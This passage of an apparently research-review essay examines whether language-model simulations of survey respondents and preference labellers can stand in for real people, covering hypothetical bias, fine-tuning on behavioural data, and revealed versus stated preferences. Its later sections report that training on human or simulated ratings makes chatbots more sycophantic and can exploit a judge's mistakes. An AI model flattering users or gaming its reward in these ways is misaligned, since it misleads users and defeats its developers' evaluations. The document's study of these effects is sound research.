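The number of real people to test first depends on the cost of a mistake. Persson and colleagues add the cost of a pilot study to the expected loss from choosing the wrong treatment. Suppose a wrong choice would cost a company $20,000, each pilot participant costs $5, and simulation alone gives a 30% chance of error. With no pilot, the expected loss is $6,000. If 200 participants reduce the chance of error to 10%, the pilot costs $1,000 and the expected loss is $2,000, for a total of $3,000. If 1,000 participants reduce it to 2%, the expected loss is only $400, but the pilot costs $5,000,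 so the total rises to $5,400. Larger pilots make sense when mistakes are expensive or the treatment is unlike anything tried before.

### Getting more realistic answers from people

Economists were trying to reduce hypothetical bias long before language models existed. One remedy, known as cheap talk, is to warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and ask them to answer as if the money were real. In 1999, Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor reported that a long warning made hypothetical votes on funding public goods match real ones. Two years later, John List found that a similar warning worked on ordinary buyers at an auction of sports cards but not on experienced dealers. A warning may also push some people's answers too low, and researchers need real choices for comparison to detect this.

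Another remedy is to give the answer a chance of having real consequences, as in the £97 lottery and one version of the £1 dictator game. Surveys about public policy can do something similar by telling respondents that officials will use the results. Respondents have to believe both this and that they would share the cost.

The third remedy is to divide stated amounts by a fixed factor. In 1994, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration proposed halving contingent-valuation estimates by default. Published estimates of the bias vary so much that halving the answer of someone who would really pay £10 could give anything from £6.75 to £15.

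It also matters whether researchers correct stated answers by subtracting or by scaling. In the charity example, 50% of people said they would give after the old appeal and 65% after the new one, while the real figures were 20% and 25%. Subtracting 30 points and multiplying by 0.4 both give the correct figure for the old appeal, but subtracting leaves the estimated effect of the new appeal at 15 points, while multiplying reduces it to 6, close to the true 5. Researchers can't tell which correction is better from real data on the old appeal alone.

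These remedies could help simulations indirectly by giving models better answers to imitate. If the remedies raised the correlation between stated answers and real choices from 0.4 to 0.7, a simulation that still correlated at 0.9 with stated answers would have a correlation with real choices between 0.32 and 0.94.

### Training on recorded answers and choices

Researchers can also train a model on human data to reduce its errors before any correction. What the model learns to predict depends on what people were doing when the data were recorded.

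| Training data | What people did | Real stakes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci210 | Answered survey questions | No, or rarely | New people, conditions, outcomes and studies |
| Psych-101 (used to train Centaur) | Made choices in psychology experiments | Probably mixed | New people and experiments |
| Amazon shopping sessions | Clicked, bought or left | Yes | New sessions |
| *Large Behavior Model* | Bought goods from retailers | Yes | Retail prediction tasks |

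SocSci210 is the largest of these by number of participants. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built it from 210 American survey experiments with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people. They trained a small Qwen model on 170 of the experiments and tested it on the other 40. They scored it by how far the simulated answers would have to move along a scale from 0 to 1 to match the human distribution.

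The distance between the untrained model's distribution of answers and the human one was 0.205, slightly worse than the 0.203 from spreading answers evenly over the scale. Training reduced the distance to 0.151, compared with 0.174 for GPT-4o. Randomly resampling the human answers gave 0.125, so the trained model was fairly close to the practical limit. But training also lowered the model's accuracy for individuals from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model that reproduces the full spread of answers must sometimes give unusual ones, and it will often assign them to the wrong person.

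In another test, the team trained a small Llama model on some conditions of an experiment and tested it on the rest. Training cut the distance between the predicted and actual answer distributions by 71%, compared with 49% when the model had to predict answers to new questions. The 71% is less impressive than it looks because most treatments shift answers only slightly, so a model could score well on a new condition by repeating the answers it had learned from the others. The test didn't measure whether the model predicted the treatment effects.

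The second figure matters more for predicting behaviour, because using answers to "Would you buy this?" to predict actual purchases means predicting a new outcome. Kolluri and colleagues tested only new survey questions, so even the 49% doesn't extend to purchases.

Centaur is a language model trained on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Its developers tested it on new participants and on experiments left out of training. Psychologists often pay small bonuses for points earned in such tasks, so some of the choices probably had real stakes. Kolluri and colleagues don't separate those choices from the rest when they describe the dataset. Winning a few pence in a laboratory game is also very different from donating £47.

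Shopping records have clearer stakes. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions, 4,432 of which ended in a purchase. Models read the pages a customer had seen and predicted the customer's next action. DeepSeek-R1, the best model not trained on the sessions, was right 11.9% of the time. A much smaller Qwen model improved from 4.3% to 17.3% after training on the sessions and on explanations that another model had generated for each action.

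For purchases, the team reported an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20% and the trained model 34%. If purchases were as common in the test sessions as in the whole dataset, predicting a purchase every time would have scored about 24%. By this measure, the untrained models did worse than always predicting a purchase, and training on real purchases raised the small model's score above that baseline. The test sessions were new but could include customers from the training data, so the gain may be smaller for customers the model hasn't seen.

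*Large Behavior Model* also reports that its model predicted purchases and responses to promotions better than general-purpose models did. Continued pre-training, in which the model keeps learning to predict text, produced most of the generalisation. Later training on example answers mainly taught the model the right format.

None of these projects tested whether training on stated answers improves predictions of real choices, or whether training on purchases helps predict a different kind of choice, such as a donation. Any statistical correction of a trained model also requires data from people who were not in its training data, because the model's errors on the people it was trained on will be unusually small.

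Real records can be so informative that the language model adds little to them. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) gave language models the purchase histories of real households and compared the simulated baskets with later real ones. The simulated baskets had about as realistic a mix of product categories as a basket copied from one of the household's earlier trips. A basket filled at random according to the household's past purchase rates, without a language model, was equally realistic in this respect.

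## What simulated answers can stand for in alignment

Correcting a simulation towards real choices makes sense only if its user wants to know what people would really choose. A charity forecasting its income does, but a developer whose assistant will manage a person's savings and refuse some of that person's requests may not, because what people do can differ both from what they say they want and from what would be good for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as proposed goals for alignment, and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

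### Choices that misreport preferences

Revealed preference theory starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as just a formal summary of what someone chooses, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. The economist Amartya Sen (1973) challenged this step from behaviour to preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. In one of his examples, a guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would take one if there were two. Anyone who saw only the first choice would conclude that she would rather have no apple, while someone who saw both might call her inconsistent, since a second apple shouldn't change whether she wants one. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

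Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, accepts that an observer has to look at motives but defends the standard framework. The guest's choices become consistent if "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" count as different options. But the observer has to know about her manners before describing the options that way, and the easiest way to learn about them is to ask her.

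In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call a person's actual interests her normative preferences. They describe five things that can make people's choices differ from their interests: defaults, complexity, limited experience, marketing, and benefits and drawbacks that arrive at different times.

Defaults have a large effect on what people do. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan after six months. Depending on which set of records it was trained on, a model would learn either that most workers don't want to save for retirement or that nearly all of them do.

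Complexity also discourages participation. For every ten extra funds on a plan's menu, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. Experience matters too, as new credit-card holders paid four times as much in fees as people who had held a card for at least four years. Few of the new holders who paid a $30 late fee did so because they valued being able to pay late.

Timing can make a person's real choices contradict each other. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, an investment costs 4 units of well-being and brings 6 units one period later. The person gives everything that lies in the future half weight. When she decides in advance, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the investment is worth

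−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1,

and she chooses it. When the moment comes, the cost counts in full:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1.

Suppose a person chooses an option in advance but declines it when the time comes. If she could have bound herself to the earlier choice, both choices would have had real consequences. An assistant told to follow her revealed preferences would still need to know which choice to follow.

Online platforms face this problem because they infer what users want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want overall. In the model, users can spend a long time on a platform and get very little out of it, and changes that steadily raise engagement can end with users abruptly quitting. Some changes in content that raise engagement make users happier and others make them less happy, so a platform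 can't tell which is happening from engagement figures alone.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds objections that are less about mistakes. People have preferences about how others should behave, and an AI that automatically acted on these could restrict other people's freedom. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has never had much may have learned to want little. And choices give reliable information only about situations people have faced, which is a serious limitation for anyone designing a new kind of assistant.

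### What a cost adds

The traditional argument for revealed preferences is that people can state a preference without having to act on it. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those, about 22% of everyone surveyed, planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

People may also describe the person they would like to be. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. Feeds built from their stated preferences differed more from the engagement-maximising feed than a random feed did. This gap doesn't show whether the participants were flattering themselves or sincerely wanted better news than they tend to click on.

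Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well an AI could predict people's choices from their earlier choices and from their written instructions. They had 267 adults in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 used either the choices or the instructions to predict what each person would pick from 13 new pairs. Each person's bonus depended on a random draw from their own new choices and the AI's, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

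| Information given to the AI | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Just two earlier choices from the harder questions predicted about as well as the instructions. The last row suggests that words could have conveyed nearly all the information, but people struggled to find the right ones. They were also poor at judging which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% delegated their decisions to the AI that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance.

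This experiment scores both methods by how well they predict later choices, so it treats revealed preference as the standard. That is reasonable for small lotteries, but it would be a strange way to design an assistant for people who want to change their habits. Beshears and colleagues cite figures in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit. An AI that predicted these smokers' next purchases from their previous ones would be very accurate, but if it acted on those predictions, it would keep buying them cigarettes. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when impatience or a wish to look good makes their words and actions differ.

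Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take self-reports at face value, but they object to ignoring them. People can also act for show, and self-reports can help predict later behaviour. Researchers can also ask about a decision hours before it happens, when there is no choice to observe. Beshears and colleagues would give choices more weight when people are confident in them, and when they have had time to learn from experience.

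By that standard, experiments with real stakes are better evidence than most everyday records, because they usually require an active decision between a few clear options. But participants may lack experience with the choice and decide differently once they have seen its consequences, as many did in the trolley experiment with human victims.

### When the stated judgement is the target

For some questions, what people do is not a truer answer than what they say. A developer might want to know how to share out scarce vaccines fairly, or whether an assistant ought to refuse to write a threatening letter. Someone may sincerely believe that assistants should refuse such requests and still make one in a bad moment, which doesn't refute her belief. Real stakes could even make people's judgement worse, because someone who would gain from a rule has a reason to call it fair.

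In other cases, the answer is only a proxy for what a person will pay, tolerate or keep using. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the answer and the behaviour conflict. If a customer says she would pay $10 a month for a chatbot but cancels when the price reaches $5, her answer was wrong. If she says a chatbot shouldn't flatter her but gives flattering replies high marks, the developer has no comparable reason to discard her answer. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) makes a similar point about assistants that take risks for their users, who may want the AI to follow "do as I say, not as I do" if they think it could do better than they do.

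Even when people's judgements are the target of alignment, those judgements can be poor, because people answer hastily or without knowing what a rule would do in practice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system, so a snapshot of those preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments, and a system could win approval by changing what people want. The remedy is to ask better questions and give people time to think, and adding a payment wouldn't help much.

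When researchers want to know people's judgements rather than predict their behaviour, hypothetical bias doesn't matter, and the only remaining error is the difference between the model's answers and people's. That error can be large on such questions, as Cui and colleagues found for scenarios about ethics. A developer who asks a model what an assistant should refuse may get answers that partly reflect the refusal policy already trained into that model.

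Hotel prices are a clear case of a proxy. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms on a user's behalf. From the choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to every feature, and converted the weights into money:

willingness to pay for a view = −(weight of the view) / (weight of the price).

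For example, if a harbour view raises a room's score by 0.6 and each extra HK$100 lowers it by 0.2, the view is worth HK$300. The models' implied values were generally higher than those of guests in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. The values were lower when the user was described as a student on a budget and higher when the user was described as a business traveller whose company was paying.

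The guests also chose between descriptions of rooms. If they exaggerated what they would pay, an assistant that chose as these models did would overspend by more than the comparison suggests.

### Piloting questions

The least demanding use of simulated participants is to try out a study before running it on people. Anthis and colleagues argue that simulations are already good enough for this, because some false positives are acceptable in a pilot that turns up interesting possibilities. Hullman and colleagues call the approach "simulate-then-validate". Researchers might learn from a simulated pilot that a task is easy to misunderstand, or which of several designs seems most promising, and then get their evidence from the human study.

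Simulated participants can help pilot a questionnaire only if the problems they run into overlap with those that people run into. Researchers can test this by comparing simulated and human pilots of the same questionnaire, including the comments of people who got confused. At this stage, it doesn't matter whether anyone would act on their answers.

A simulated pilot that finds a problem is more informative than one that finds none. Models process every word of the instructions and can recall obscure facts, so a question that causes no trouble in simulation may still confuse tired people. Using the pilot to discard ideas is also risky. If a developer simulates 20 ways of explaining a refusal and tests only the best five on people, the human study will expose any bad explanation among the five, but it won't identify a good one that the simulation ranked sixth.

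### Ranking policies and responses

Suppose the developer wants to use a simulation to choose between options. The simulated scores can all be far too high as long as they put the options in the right order. For options j and k,

simulated gap = real gap + (error for j − error for k),

where each error is the hypothetical bias and the imitation error added together. Suppose 30% of users would keep using assistant j and 26% would keep using assistant k. If the errors are 20 and 22 points, the simulated figures are 50% and 48%, and the order survives. If the errors are 20 and 26 points, the figures are 50% and 52%, and the developer picks the wrong assistant. Close contests therefore need much more accurate simulations than lopsided ones.

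*PRISM-X* gives unusually direct evidence on ranking because it compares how 497 people and simulated versions of them ranked four chatbots. Two of the chatbots had extra training on human preferences, one had none, and the fourth received a description of the user in its prompt. Across all participants, the strength of preference for each chatbot correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 between people and simulations.

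That correlation covers only four chatbots, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The simulated users also swapped the top two chatbots when they judged the real conversations. The swap may not matter, since the people's own rankings didn't reliably separate those two, but it illustrates that simulations are least helpful for comparing chatbots that are close in quality, which is where a developer most needs help.

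The results for individuals were much weaker.

| | Picked the person's favourite | Put a pair of chatbots in the person's order |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, reading the real conversations | 40% | 61% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| The person's own ratings | 69% | 79% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

(The last column is calculated from Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2.)

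Both sets of results can be right, because errors about individuals partly cancel when researchers average over hundreds of people. A simulation like this could help choose one chatbot for everybody, but it would be a poor way to choose a different one for each user. Yet *PRISM-X* notes that researchers typically test personalised chatbots on simulated users.

The human rankings are themselves stated preferences. Participants' ratings and their willingness to pay for a subscription favoured the same chatbot 72% of the time, but the subscription was hypothetical, so this only shows agreement between two stated preferences. Explicit preferences agreed with behaviour, such as which chatbot people wrote to first and how much they wrote, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Those behaviours are weak evidence too, since people gave up nothing by writing to one chatbot first. To learn which chatbot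 people would keep using, a developer would have to assign each person one at random and measure how many return to it.

### Preference labels for training

Training is the most demanding use because it optimizes the model for whatever earns good labels. More labels will average out a judge's random mistakes, but if she consistently prefers flattering answers, the extra labels will teach the model to flatter more reliably. The sales agents trained on overly patient customers would have the same problem.

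Human labels already have this flaw. In *PRISM-X*, the two chatbots trained on people's ratings scored 0.5 points higher than the other two for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.6 points higher for behaving like a friend. People rewarded both traits, as well as length. Each extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied the odds that they would choose it by 1.57.

The simulated users preferred length and sycophancy about as much as people did. Replacing people with them would therefore keep that flaw and add a new one, since the simulated users were much more swayed by a chatbot's position on the screen.

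Recent projects in which a model supplies or predicts people's preferences differ in what they use as a check.

| Work | What the model supplies | Human evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRISM-X* | Rankings of chatbots | The same people's rankings | Stated |
| Reusens and colleagues | Choices of hotel room | Earlier guests' choices between described rooms | Stated |
| Ellis and Huang | Choices between lotteries | The same people's paid choices | Revealed |
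| *Mirroring Users* (2025) | Choices among recommended items | Recorded user behaviour | Revealed |

*Mirroring Users* trains simulated users on real feedback. In most of the tests, they reproduce real behaviour better than the most advanced commercial models do. Comparing simulated with real behaviour is a sensible check for a simulator of behaviour. But a recommendation system that learned from these simulated users could also learn to serve the impulses that people regret.

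*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closest to using simulated people as a source of training feedback. A small Qwen model plays users whose reactions continuously update another model. One persona, an "engaged learner", is instructed to give only positive feedback and to accept refusals without objection. Because the prompt dictates the reactions, the experiment can show how steady, harmless encouragement affects a model, but not what real users would encourage.

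Simulated labels are safe to train on only if training can't exploit the judge's mistakes. High agreement with human labels on a fixed set of answers doesn't establish this, because training produces new answers and favours the ones the judge overrates. A better test would be to train one assistant on simulated labels and another on human labels, then have people compare the two without knowing which is which. If the target is continued use or long-term benefit, the developer would also need to follow those people for some weeks.

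### The defence and the reply

Most of this criticism also applies to human surveys. Developers already train on ratings that have no consequences for the rater, so anyone who rejects simulated labels only because they are hypothetical should reject those ratings too. Anthis and colleagues note that people's wish to look good also affects the human data used to improve simulations, which makes it hard to tell what a correct simulation would be. When a developer needs only a rough ranking, as with the four chatbots, a simulation may provide it for a tiny fraction of the cost.

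People's vignette answers also have hypothetical bias, but that doesn't justify adding imitation error, which a larger simulated sample won't average out. Simulated raters also can't provide later feedback that an assistant they approved was annoying to use.

On questions about fair rules, people may want an actual say in how an assistant treats them, which even a perfect prediction of their answers would not give them.

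Hullman and colleagues consider models unsuitable substitutes for people when confirming a hypothesis. Even if a developer statistically corrects the simulated answers, they need human data on the quantity that matters, which is people's considered judgements for a refusal policy and their payments for a subscription price.
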